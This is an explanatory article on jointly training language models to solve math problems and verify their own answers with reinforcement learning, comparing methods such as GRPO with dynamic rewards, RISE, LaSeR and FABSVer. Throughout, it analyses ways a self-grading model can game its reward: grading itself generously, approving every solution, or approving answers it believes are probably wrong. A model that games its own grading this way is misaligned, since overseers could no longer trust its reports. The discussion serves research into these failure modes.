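# Training Language Models to Verify Their Own Answers with Joint Reinforcement Learning, and the Risks of Self-Grading

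## What does it mean to train a model to check its own answers?

Self-verification is a language model's judgment of whether its own response is correct. Anyone can ask a chatbot to double-check its work, but since 2025 several research groups have trained this skill directly through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's responses and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. In joint training, a single run updates one set of parameters on two tasks, solving problems and verifying the solutions. A model that can tell its good answers from its bad ones can attempt a problem sixteen times and return the attempt it rates highest, without needing a second model to choose. The worry is that the model is grading its own work, and how much this matters depends mostly on whether anything outside the model ever checks its judgments.

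In one problem from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, Tim cancels a cable package that costs 60 dollars a month. He replaces it with Netflix for 10 dollars and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost 10 dollars each, at 20 percent off. The bundle costs 16 dollars, so his new total is 26 dollars and he saves 34. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) includes a model-written solution that overlooks the word "each", prices the bundle at 8 dollars and arrives at savings of 42. The rest of the arithmetic is correct, and the solution reads well.

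### Policy, reward and advantage

The policy is the model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the preceding text. For Tim's problem, a policy might place a quarter of its probability on solutions that end in 34 and the rest on solutions that end in 42, and training is meant to change those proportions.

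The reward is a number attached to a response, here 1 for an answer of 34 and 0 for anything else. A raw reward is a poor guide to how hard to push, since a correct answer to a problem that the model always gets right carries no news. Algorithms therefore work with the advantage, which is how much better a response scored than some baseline. Older methods such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) train an additional network to estimate the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes it from the model's other attempts at the same prompt. The algorithm samples a group of G responses, collects their rewards, and computes for each response

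$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Suppose the model tries Tim's problem four times and reaches 34 once and 42 three times. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then raises the probability of the correct solution and lowers that of the others, with a clip on how much credit any one step can earn for changing a token's probability. Every token in a response shares the same advantage, so the update penalizes both the misread "each" and the correct subtraction after it. If all four attempts agree, right or wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reinforcement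 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than related methods because it computes each advantage only by comparison with other responses to the same prompt.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name from the open training recipe *Tülu 3* (2024), a program checks whether the model's answers are correct and supplies the reward. Many such recipes add a KL penalty, which grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from those of a reference copy. In the *Tülu 3* experiments, a weaker penalty let the model drift further, and its average score across a wider set of tests usually fell. Some later recipes still drop the penalty, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) and *AgentMath* (2025), which does so to encourage exploration. Both are for mathematical reasoning, where a final answer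 is hard to fake.

### What can serve as a verifier

A verifier is anything that judges whether a response is correct. The simplest kind is a rule-based checker. For example, a program extracts the final number from Tim's solution, compares his 42 with the 34 in the answer key, and returns 0. This takes very little compute, and fluent prose doesn't affect the result. But the program doesn't check the reasoning, so it would pass a solution that reached 34 through two errors that cancel out. It also needs an answer key, which proofs and essays don't have.

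A scoring model is a neural network that reads the problem and the solution and outputs a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the solution is correct. Developers train it on solutions labelled right or wrong. The scoring model that Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues tested gave Tim's 42 a score of 0.999.

A generative verifier instead writes a critique and ends with "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether the answer is correct. The probability it assigns to "Yes" is the score, and averaging over several sampled critiques (32 in these experiments) reduces the effect of mistakes in any one of them. On Tim's problem, the generative verifier marked the line about the bundle incorrect, recalculated the price as 16 dollars, and gave a score of 0.0015. One hand-picked example proves little, but using a verifier of this kind to choose among solutions written by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro also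 raised the share of GSM8K test problems solved from 73 to 93.4 percent.

A generative verifier writes its verdict as ordinary text, so it needs no special output layer, and the same network can also write solutions. Joint training relies on this ability to do both. A verifier of any form is external if training the policy does not change the verifier's parameters.

### Is checking easier than solving?

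The case for self-verification rests on the old intuition that recognizing a right answer is easier than finding one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the usual explanation that solving means searching a large space of candidates, while checking means examining one. Any verifier can in principle solve a problem by proposing candidates and testing each, so the extra work in solving is the search. The P versus NP question in computer science is whether a clever method can always avoid that search. Sudoku is the standard example. Filling a large grid may take a lot of trial and error, but checking a filled one takes a single pass over its rows, columns and boxes.

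What is true of the best possible algorithm may not be true of a particular neural network. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model's accuracy improves when it checks its own answers. They had a model answer each question 128 times and used its own verdicts to filter the answers. They defined the generation-verification gap as the accuracy after filtering minus the accuracy before. A positive gap means that the verdicts contain usable information. On four-by-four Sudokus, filtering raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2, an open-weight Chinese model, by 17 percentage points from 8.8 percent. The 7-billion-parameter version had a gap of roughly zero, although these puzzles are very easy to check. The researchers guess that pretraining text contains plenty of checked mathematics but very little checked Sudoku.

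Checking gave almost no help on trivia. On 3,610 factual questions, the gap stayed below one percentage point at every model size, even for the largest model, which answered 41 percent correctly. A model that lacks a fact has no other way to test an answer, because there is nothing to work out. However, *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that they could confirm a fact before they could produce it, though the difference shrank as training went on. The two results differ partly because the tests did. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre gave the models true or false candidates from outside, whereas Song's filter had to sort a model's own answers, and the wrong ones there are exactly those the model already finds plausible. In the invented-fact experiments, after further training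 replaced an old answer with a new one, the models produced only the new answer but still accepted both.

In other tasks, checking an answer is inherently harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of writing down two networks of points and lines that differ in structure. Producing such a pair is trivial, since one network can be given an extra line, but it can be hard to tell whether an arbitrary pair differs in structure or is the same network with its points relabelled.

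Tim's problem falls somewhere in the middle. Nobody can confirm 34 just by looking at it, so a checker has to price the bundle again and read "each" correctly this time. *Heimdall* (Shi and Jin, 2025) describes a separate verifier trained for competition mathematics. The verifier used two methods, going forward through the steps and working backward from a conclusion to see whether it fits the given conditions. Working backward is the shortcut, but it is available for only some problems. The paper also found that how hard a problem was to solve did not reliably predict how hard it was to check. The verifier misjudged 17 of 64 solutions to one problem that the solver got right two times in three.

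For harder mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three leading models grade the individual steps of their own solutions, and compared their grades with those of human annotators. On all but a few problems, the share of steps the models graded correctly was higher than the share they had written correctly. That is encouraging, but a grader that approved every step would agree with the annotators as often as the steps were right. The result therefore shows that the models graded better than blanket approval would, but it does not show how much easier checking is than solving.

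### Who marks the verdict

Suppose the model answers 42. When asked to check its answer, it writes a critique that repeats the misreading and ends in "Yes". A training run can treat that verdict in two ways.

| | What the verdict is compared with | Reward for the verdict "Yes" | Reward for the answer 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded self-verification | The answer key, which has 34 | 0, because the verdict is wrong | 0, from the rule-based checker |
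| Self-grading | Nothing | None; the verdict is itself the mark | 1, because the verdict is "Yes" |

In grounded self-verification, training grades the model's verdict against the answer key. *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a rule of this type, in which a verdict gets a reward of 1 if it matches the rule-based checker's label and 0 otherwise. Approving a wrong answer therefore gets no reward, and "No" would have been the rewarded verdict on 42. The key is needed only during training. Afterwards the model can judge its answers to problems for which nobody has a key, which is the purpose of the training.

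In self-grading, the model's own verdict on each answer sets the reward. Suppose that in the same four attempts at Tim's problem, the model's verdicts repeat the misreading behind most of its solutions, so that it passes the three 42s and rejects the correct answer, 34. The rewards are now 1, 1, 1, 0, and GRPO gives each 42 an advantage of about +0.58 and the 34 about −1.73. The same formula now pushes the model toward its own mistake. There is also a risk that the model will grade itself more generously once its verdicts determine its reward.

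Developers accept the risk because answer keys are scarce. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds and Lopez (2025) used a model's own judgments as the reward on integrals and on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They used no reference solutions and report an 8 percent improvement over the baseline for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model that also wrote its own practice problems. Both tasks suit the method unusually well because anyone can check a Countdown answer by doing the arithmetic and an integral by differentiating it.

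### History

The modern line of work begins with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced GSM8K. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a verifier on the labels. At test time the verifier ranked 100 new solutions and the top one became the answer, which helped about as much as making the model thirty times larger. Performance began to fall past 400 candidates, probably, they suggest, because searching more candidates turns up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They kept the solver and verifier separate to prevent overfitting but saw no obstacle in principle to combining them. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model criticize and rewrite its own harmful responses according to a short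 list of written principles. For reinforcement learning, they used a separate feedback model to compare pairs of responses, then trained a preference model on its choices to supply the reward. AI judgment had therefore replaced human labels for harmlessness, but the policy was not strictly grading itself.

Despite enthusiasm for self-correction, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that asking models to review their answers and try again could lower accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of GSM8K fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 after one round and 89.0 after two. When they used the true labels to decide which answers to leave alone, accuracy rose to 97.5 percent, so the model's problem was that it could not reliably judge which answers needed fixing. These results apply to the models of that time. Silver, Sun and colleagues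 (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, found that later open-weight models often repair errors planted in their reasoning, though a planted error may be easier for a model to notice than its own.

Researchers developed both ways of using a verdict in 2024. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) had Llama 2 70B score its own responses out of 5 and trained it to prefer its highest-scored response to its lowest. Over three iterations, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on an instruction-following test judged by GPT-4 rose from 9.9 to 20.4 percent, but its mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained their generative verifiers on labelled solutions and added correct solutions to imitate, so that one model learned both to check and to solve from fixed examples. In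 2025, Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained the two tasks together with reinforcement learning, in what they believe was the first framework to unify them in that way. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then found that as models got better at solving problems, their ability to judge their own solutions to those problems did not improve to match, which is a reason to train checking explicitly.

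## How does one training run teach both solving and checking?

The self-verification method published by Zhang and colleagues in 2025 makes a small addition to ordinary RLVR. The model solves problems, a rule-based checker marks the solutions against an answer key, and the model then practices predicting those marks. GRPO updates the same parameters on both tasks. The researchers tested the method on two small open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which writes fairly short solutions, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at much greater length.

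### One loop, two kinds of prompt

Suppose the model attempts Tim's cable problem eight times, the group size in these experiments. Six attempts arrive at 34 and two at 42. The checker marks all eight, and GRPO turns the marks into advantages as usual. The program then stores the problem and all eight solutions in a buffer.

At a later step, the program takes one of these solutions from the buffer, say one that answers 42, and builds a verification prompt around it. The prompt is a conversation in which the model has just given this solution and the user asks for a step-by-step check ending in "Yes" or "No". The model writes eight critiques of the solution. Since 42 doesn't match the answer key, the critiques that end in "No" get the reward, and the update makes them more likely. The reward depends only on the final word, so a critique that rejects 42 because of an imaginary error in the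 subtraction gets the same reward as one that points out the misread "each".

Each training step uses 128 prompts, some with fresh problems to solve and others with stored solutions to critique. Each response is rewarded only for its own task, so a bad critique never lowers the reward for the solution it discusses.

Both models needed some adjustment. The Qwen model tended to write code that was never run. This did little harm to its solutions but spoiled its critiques, so the researchers subtracted 0.5 from the reward for any response containing code, and another 0.5 for any verdict without a critique. For the long-reasoning model, the program deletes the reasoning from each solution before requesting a verdict, to keep the prompt short. That model therefore checks only its final write-up.

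After training, the verdicts help to choose among several attempts. For each attempt $i$ with answer $a_i$, the model writes one critique, and the probability it assigns to "Yes" becomes the score $s_i$. The chosen answer is the one with the most weighted votes:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} (1 + \alpha s_i)$$

If $\alpha$ is 0, this is a plain majority vote. Suppose three attempts answer 34 and score 0.9 each, while five answer 42 and score 0.1 each. With $\alpha = 1$, the totals are 5.7 for 34 and 5.5 for 42, so 34 wins despite having fewer votes. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the totals are about 3.3 and 5.1, so 42 wins. Zhang and colleagues used 1 for the larger model and 0.1 for the smaller one, whose verdicts were less reliable.

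### Why the solutions have to be recent

The solver changes during training, so old solutions in the buffer become less useful. Early solutions contain errors that the model soon stops making, and learning to spot them helps little later. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only solutions from the last 60 training steps. This kept the data close to on-policy, which means generated by the current version of the model. A limit of 20 steps made training less stable, and limits above 60 made verdicts somewhat less accurate towards the end, though the differences were small.

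Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, used no buffer. In their method, RISE, the model writes solutions and critiques them within the same step. They also tried training verification on solutions from the final version of a model that had trained only on solving, with the amount of verification data unchanged. The resulting models solved problems about as well as the RISE models but judged their own solutions much less accurately. So a delay of a few dozen steps seems to do little harm, but solutions from another training run are a poor substitute, even when that run started from the same base model and used the same problems.

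### When most answers are right

A verifier can earn a high reward by approving every solution. In the example, a model that answers "Yes" to all eight solutions is right six times, so it averages 0.75 under the plain 0-or-1 reward, while a perfect verifier averages 1. The average for approving everything rises as the solver improves, because more of the solutions are correct. Zhang and colleagues found the plain reward ineffective for this reason and replaced it with what they call a dynamic reward.

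Let $G$ be the number of attempts at a problem, of which $G_c$ are correct and $G_i$ are incorrect. The reward is $2G_i/G$ for accepting a correct attempt and $2G_c/G$ for rejecting an incorrect one. Wrong verdicts still get 0. If six of eight attempts are correct, a correct "Yes" gets 0.5 and a correct "No" gets 1.5, because incorrect attempts are rarer.

| Verdicts on the eight solutions | Average plain reward | Average dynamic reward |
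|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to all | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| "No" to all | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Correct every time | 1 | 0.75 |

Always judging attempts correct now does no better than always judging them incorrect. For any share $p$ of correct attempts, either constant verdict averages $2p(1-p)$, half of the $4p(1-p)$ that a perfect judge averages.

The dynamic reward also changes how sure the model has to be before it should approve a solution. Under the plain reward, "Yes" has the higher expected reward whenever the solution is more likely right than wrong. Under the dynamic reward, if six of eight attempts at a problem are correct, "Yes" has the higher expected reward only when the chance that this particular solution is right exceeds the problem's 75 percent success rate. The model therefore needs evidence that the solution is more likely to be right than an average attempt.

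### Dividing by the standard deviation undoes most of the correction

The averages above run over eight different solutions. GRPO never compares those. A verification prompt contains one solution, and the group consists of eight verdicts on it, so within a group every correct verdict has the same value. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If a factor $c$ multiplies every reward in the group, it multiplies the mean and the standard deviation too, and it cancels:

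$$\frac{c\,r_i - c\,\mu}{c\,\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If six verdicts on one of the correct solutions are "Yes" and two are "No", the plain reward has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, which gives each "Yes" an advantage of +0.58 and each "No" an advantage of −1.73. Under the dynamic reward, a "Yes" is worth 0.5, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, and the advantages are again +0.58 and −1.73. On an incorrect solution, the factor of 1.5 cancels out in the same way.

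The cancellation matters because the imbalance comes from the number of prompts. If a model cannot yet tell its correct solutions from its incorrect ones, each of the six correct solutions in the example pushes it towards "Yes", and each of the two incorrect ones pushes it towards "No" with the same average force. The net result is a strong push towards approving everything. The dynamic reward would balance the two sides, since six times 0.5 equals two times 1.5, but dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in reward size and restores the six-to-two imbalance.

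The paper's formula for the advantage divides by the group's standard deviation, and its appendix lists no setting that removes this division. The appendix describes the remaining settings as similar to those of verl, the software that ran the training, where the division is part of standard GRPO. verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* page lists turning it off as one of the changes needed for Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a similar software library, also describes subtracting each group's mean but dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Removing the division or using the whole batch's standard deviation would preserve the three-to-one weighting.

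The dynamic reward still has some effect despite the division. If all eight attempts at a problem are correct, $G_i$ is 0, so a "Yes" earns nothing and every verdict on those solutions gets a reward of 0. The model learns nothing from these verdicts, whereas the plain reward would have trained it further to say "Yes". The same happens when all eight attempts are wrong. The dynamic reward therefore removes the most one-sided problems from verification training, and there are more of these as the solver improves. In the 7B run, the fixed penalties also break the cancellation, because a correct verdict without a critique gets a net reward of 0 if the factor is 0.5 and 1 if it is 1.5. But the model stopped incurring these penalties after a few steps.

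In an experiment comparing the two rewards, the dynamic one made the 7B model's verdicts clearly more accurate throughout training but helped the 1.5B model less. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller model lacked the capacity to use a reward that reflects difficulty. However, with the division in place, the reward hardly reflects difficulty, so the gain more likely comes from removing one-sided problems. A run that used the plain reward but skipped those problems would show whether this is true.

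Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), when groups are large, GRPO weights a small improvement on a prompt by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the current success rate on that prompt. Very easy and very hard prompts therefore count for more than those in between. If the model rejects an incorrect solution only one time in twenty, the weight is about 4.6, compared with 2 for a solution on which its verdicts split evenly. The extra weight falls on the errors that a lenient judge misses. But with only eight verdicts, there is a 66 percent chance that none is "No", in which case the verdicts are all the same and the model learns nothing from them.

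### Two other ways to combine the tasks

RISE uses PPO, which trains an additional network, the critic, to predict the reward. At each step, the model writes eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems. The program picks 128 of these 8,192 solutions, and the model writes eight critiques of each. A single update then trains the model on solutions and critiques in the same batch. Liu and colleagues used this method to train Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 8,523 problems of medium to high difficulty from a competition mathematics collection.

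The checker in RISE gives a solution 1 if the final answer is correct and in the required box, −0.5 if it is in the box but wrong, and −1 if there is no box. The verification prompt explains these criteria, and the model has to predict the score. Its verdict counts as correct if it matches the checker's score. Reusing that score removes the need for separate labels, but it makes part of the task trivial, because noticing a missing box takes no mathematics. The prompt presents the solution as a "tentative response" and doesn't mention who wrote it, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' conversation format the solution appears as the model's own earlier turn.

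With the settings in RISE, each token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. Different tokens in a response can therefore get different credit, which GRPO doesn't allow. One critic serves both tasks, so it has to learn how likely the model is to solve a given problem and how likely it is to judge a given solution correctly. A factor like the one in the dynamic reward would keep its effect here, since subtracting a prediction doesn't rescale the reward. But the published algorithm has no such factor, and no step for balancing correct and incorrect solutions among the 128.

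Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Solving to Verifying*, returned to GRPO. Their method, GRPO-Verif, has the model write eight solutions to a problem and one critique of each. Solutions get +1 if correct, −1 if incorrect and −1.5 if they contain no valid answer, and verdicts follow the same scheme. The training objective for each solution $y_i$ and its critique $v_i$ is a weighted sum:

$$J = J_{\text{solve}}(y_i) + 0.2 \, J_{\text{verify}}(v_i)$$

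Each part of the training objective multiplies the advantage by the ratio of new to old token probabilities and averages over the tokens, so a long solution doesn't outweigh a short critique just because it has more tokens. The weight of 0.2 is applied to the verification part after the advantage is computed. If the verification rewards were multiplied by 0.2 instead, the division used to compute the advantage would cancel the weight.

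GRPO-Verif treats the eight critiques as one group, even though each concerns a different solution. Suppose again that six solutions are correct and the model passes all eight. Six verdicts get +1 and two get −1, which gives advantages of +0.58 and −1.73. Training therefore pushes the model to stop passing the two wrong solutions, although no verdict in the group rejected anything. Eight identical verdicts on a single solution, as in the method of Zhang and colleagues, would have produced advantages of zero. However, grouping different solutions makes the advantages noisier. A correct verdict on an obvious case scores above the group average even if any critique would have reached it, and an understandable mistake on a subtle case scores below it. Wang and colleagues call the result a "loose estimator" of the advantage. They tested the method on one model, Qwen2.5-3B, with 6,000 training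 problems and one value of the weight, so the weight's effect on the balance between solving and checking is still unknown.

All these methods grade one solution at a time rather than comparing pairs. They also reward solving and verification separately, as does the multi-task version from Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues found that training on verification alone can improve solving.

### A verdict without a critique

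*LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reads the verdict from the probability that the model assigns to one particular token immediately after finishing a solution, instead of having the model write a critique. The idea comes from a standard result about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

Suppose that the verdict is a single token $z$, written after a solution $y$ to a problem $x$. Its reward $r(z)$ is 1 if the verdict is correct, and every other token gets 0. Training maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible policy for this objective takes the reference probabilities and tilts them towards the rewarded token:

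$$\pi^*(z \mid x,y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x,y)\, e^{r(z)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{z'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(z' \mid x,y)\, e^{r(z')/\beta}$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(z) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(z \mid x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x,y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Now let $z$ be the token that stands for "correct". Its reward is 1 after a correct solution and 0 after an incorrect one, which is the same as the checker's mark. If the last term is small enough to ignore, the mark equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of a probability ratio. Training can therefore adjust the probability of $z$ directly to make the formula match the mark, without sampling verdicts and rewarding them. To do this, it adds the squared difference between the formula's value and the mark to the ordinary RLVR loss, with a weight of 0.1.

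Everything depends on the last term. If the reference model gives the rewarded token a probability of $q$, then

$$Z = 1 - q + q\,e^{1/\beta}$$

Yang and colleagues argue that $q$ is practically zero, because models don't normally predict a verdict after marking the end of a response. But $q$ has to stay small even after multiplication by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, at their $\beta$ of 0.1. They measured $q$ below $e^{-9}$ for common words such as "Yes" and below $e^{-20}$ for tokens that the model never uses. Multiplying these limits by $e^{10}$ gives about 2.7 and 0.00005, so only the second guarantees a small product.

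| Reference probability $q$ | $Z$ | Ignored term, $\beta \log Z$ | Probability needed to signal "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e^{-9}$, about 1 in 8,100 | 3.7 | 0.13 | $e^{1}$, or 2.7 |
| $e^{-20}$, about 1 in 485 million | 1.00005 | 0.000005 | $e^{-10}$, or 0.00005 |

At a reference probability of $e^{-9}$, the approximation fails. The ignored term is 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and to match a mark of 1, the token would need a probability of 2.7, which is impossible. At $e^{-20}$ the error is negligible. The method therefore needs an unused token, and for the two Qwen-based models the researchers chose a marker reserved for image input, with a reference probability of about $e^{-23}$. They said they chose it to make the approximation more accurate and training more stable, but with these settings a common word near the $e^{-9}$ limit wouldn't work at all.

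The reference probability of the unused token hardly varies from one solution to the next, so a constant can replace it, and the reference model doesn't have to process the solution. The score then becomes

$$s = 0.1 \times \left(\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x,y) + 23\right)$$

Training raises the token's probability to $e^{-13}$, about 1 in 440,000, for a correct solution and leaves it at $e^{-23}$, about 1 in 10 billion, for an incorrect one. The threshold between the two verdicts is a score of 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of $e^{-18}$. The model would almost never write the token in either case, and the verdict depends only on how unlikely the token is.

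Keeping these probabilities tiny also helps preserve the model's ability to solve problems. When Yang and colleagues instead trained the model to predict a verdict token with a probability near 1, its rewards for solving fell markedly. Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 was also harmful. It raises the target probability for a correct solution to $e^{-3}$, or about 5 percent, which requires a much larger change to the model's predictions. Putting more weight on the squared error also hurt solving.

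LaSeR corrects for label imbalance by weighting the loss. If a batch has six correct solutions and two incorrect ones, each correct one gets a weight of 2/3 and each incorrect one a weight of 2, so both classes contribute equally. The dynamic reward uses the same three-to-one ratio, but here the ratio takes full effect because no division follows.

After a warm-up period, the method goes beyond grounded self-verification by using the model's own scores to train solving. The advantage for solving becomes 90 percent rule-based and 10 percent based on those scores, with each part normalized within the group. The model still learns to produce the scores from the answer key. The researchers hoped that the self-graded part would provide finer distinctions than 0 and 1 and soften the rule-based checker's occasional mistakes. They left it out when the scores in a group differed very little, since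 normalization would inflate trivial differences. They also left it out for general reasoning questions outside mathematics, because the scores were less accurate there and including them made performance worse.

A model that gives its verdict in a single token can't do any further work to check its solution. With a written critique, it can recalculate the price of the bundle after a wrong solution to Tim's problem, which can reveal the missing "each". LaSeR's verdict can only reflect signs of error that the network had already computed by the time it finished writing the solution.

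### What the checking costs

The methods differ greatly in how much extra text the model has to write.

| Method | Extra generation in training | Extra generation for a verdict afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Eight critiques per verification prompt, in a batch shared with problems | One critique |
| RISE | Eight critiques for 128 of 8,192 solutions, or one-eighth more responses | One critique |
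| GRPO-Verif | One critique per solution, or twice as many responses | One critique |
| LaSeR | None | One token |
| FABSVer | A critique at the end of every solution, with no second prompt | None beyond the critique in the same response |

Yang and colleagues estimate that writing a separate critique doubles the compute needed for each sample. That estimate is too high if critiques are shorter than solutions. In Zhang and colleagues' work, the 7B model used 24 percent as many tokens for verifying as for solving, and the 1.5B model used 35 percent. At those lengths, one critique per solution would add about a quarter to a third more text, and the model would also have to read each solution again. Wang and colleagues list the added training compute and delay as a limitation of their method.

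Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, reduced the cost by having the model write the solution and the verdict in one response. The model reasons, answers, checks the answer and ends with "Correct" or "Incorrect", and GRPO gives the whole response a single reward:

| | Correct verdict | Incorrect verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 1 | 0.5 |
| Incorrect solution | 0.25 | 0 |

A model can't gain by failing on purpose under this scheme. A deliberately wrong answer marked "Incorrect" earns 0.25, and a sincere attempt with the same verdict earns at least that much on average. But the rewards favour approval. If the model thinks its solution has a probability $p$ of being right, "Correct" has an expected reward of $p$ and "Incorrect" has $0.25 + 0.25p$. "Correct" is the better choice whenever $p$ is above one-third, so a model maximising its reward would approve many answers it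 believes are probably wrong.

A model also gains little by telling right solutions from wrong ones when most of its solutions are right. If six of eight are correct, a model that always approves averages 0.75, and a perfect judge averages only 0.81. This fits what happened early in training, when the models marked nearly everything "Correct" and their verdicts became more accurate only because their solutions did. Pan and colleagues call this free-riding. Once solving improved more slowly, the models began to recognize their errors, and the accuracy of their verdicts rose again.

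Combining the rewards also means that a wrong verdict can penalize a correct solution, because every token in a response shares the same advantage. Suppose that five responses are correct and approved, one is correct but rejected, and two are wrong but approved. The rewards average about 0.69, so the correct solution with the wrong verdict, at 0.5, gets an advantage of −0.44. The update then makes that solution less likely. Pan and colleagues consider this coupling a benefit because it gives the model a stronger incentive to learn both skills. In the methods with separate rewards, a wrong verdict can't penalize the solution.

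FABSVer also changes the KL penalty. The researchers noticed that progress slowed once the policy stopped moving away from the reference model, and they proved that the expected reward can't exceed

$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r}\right]$$

With a fixed reference model, the second term is constant, so a stalled KL divergence puts a ceiling on the reward. The researchers therefore replaced the reference model with the current policy after every four passes through the training problems, which improved both solving and verifying. However, the ceiling may not explain the improvement. If the reference model gets a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the second term is 0.62, and a divergence of just 0.38 lifts the ceiling to 1, the highest possible reward. The simpler explanation is that the KL penalty was keeping the policy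 too close to the reference model. GRPO-Verif and LaSeR avoid the problem by training the solver without a KL penalty.

On the same type of GPU, FABSVer took 98 GPU-hours to train the 1.5B model, compared with 192 for RISE. The figures were 136 and 192 for the 3B model, and 244 and 384 for the 7B model. Pan and colleagues attribute the saving to merging the two tasks. They point out that writing $m$ separate verdicts on each of $k$ solutions to $N$ problems increases the number of responses from $Nk$ to $Nk(1+m)$. But at its default setting, RISE critiques only a small sample of its solutions, and the critiques make up just a ninth of its responses. Removing them all couldn't halve the training time. Much of the saving must come from other differences between the two methods. One likely source is the critic network, which PPO has to train alongside the model and GRPO doesn't need.

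## Does learning to check make a model better at solving?

Training small models to check answers to math problems usually makes them slightly better at solving the problems too. In the most surprising result, Chen and colleagues rewarded models only for their verdicts, not their answers, and these models solved problems about as well as models trained only on solving.

### Training on verdicts alone

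Chen and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on a standard set of mathematics problems. They trained each model in two separate runs of 1,000 steps, one rewarding correct answers and the other rewarding correct verdicts on answers.

In the verdict run, the model still writes eight solutions to each of 128 problems at every step, and a rule-based checker labels them, but the labels are used only to grade the model's verdicts. The program discards solutions without a clear final answer, along with any problem that the model got wrong all eight times. It then picks 128 solutions from a wide range of problems, half correct and half incorrect, so a model that approves everything is right only half the time. The model critiques each of these solutions eight times.

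| Model size | Accuracy, trained on solving | Accuracy, trained on judging | Tokens per solution, solving | Tokens per solution, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The accuracies are averages over six mathematics tests. At 7B the averages are nearly tied, but the scores on individual tests differ more. The judging-only model did better on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems (74.7 against 70.9 percent), but worse on the 2025 AIME, a hard American school competition (11.7 against 18.1 percent). The AIME tests have only 30 problems each, so a few problems can change the score a lot.

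Two details make the result less striking. The judging-only run generates about twice as many responses per step, because the model has to write the solutions before it can critique them. The solving-only models also seem to be a weak baseline on MATH500. Liu and colleagues measured 73.8 there for the same 7B starting model without further training, which is higher than Chen and colleagues' model scored after 1,000 steps of solving-only training. The two groups used different sampling settings, so the comparison is rough. Solving-only training clearly improved scores on harder tests, though. The trained model reached 65.3 on AMC23, another competition set, where Liu and colleagues measured 50.6 for the starting model.

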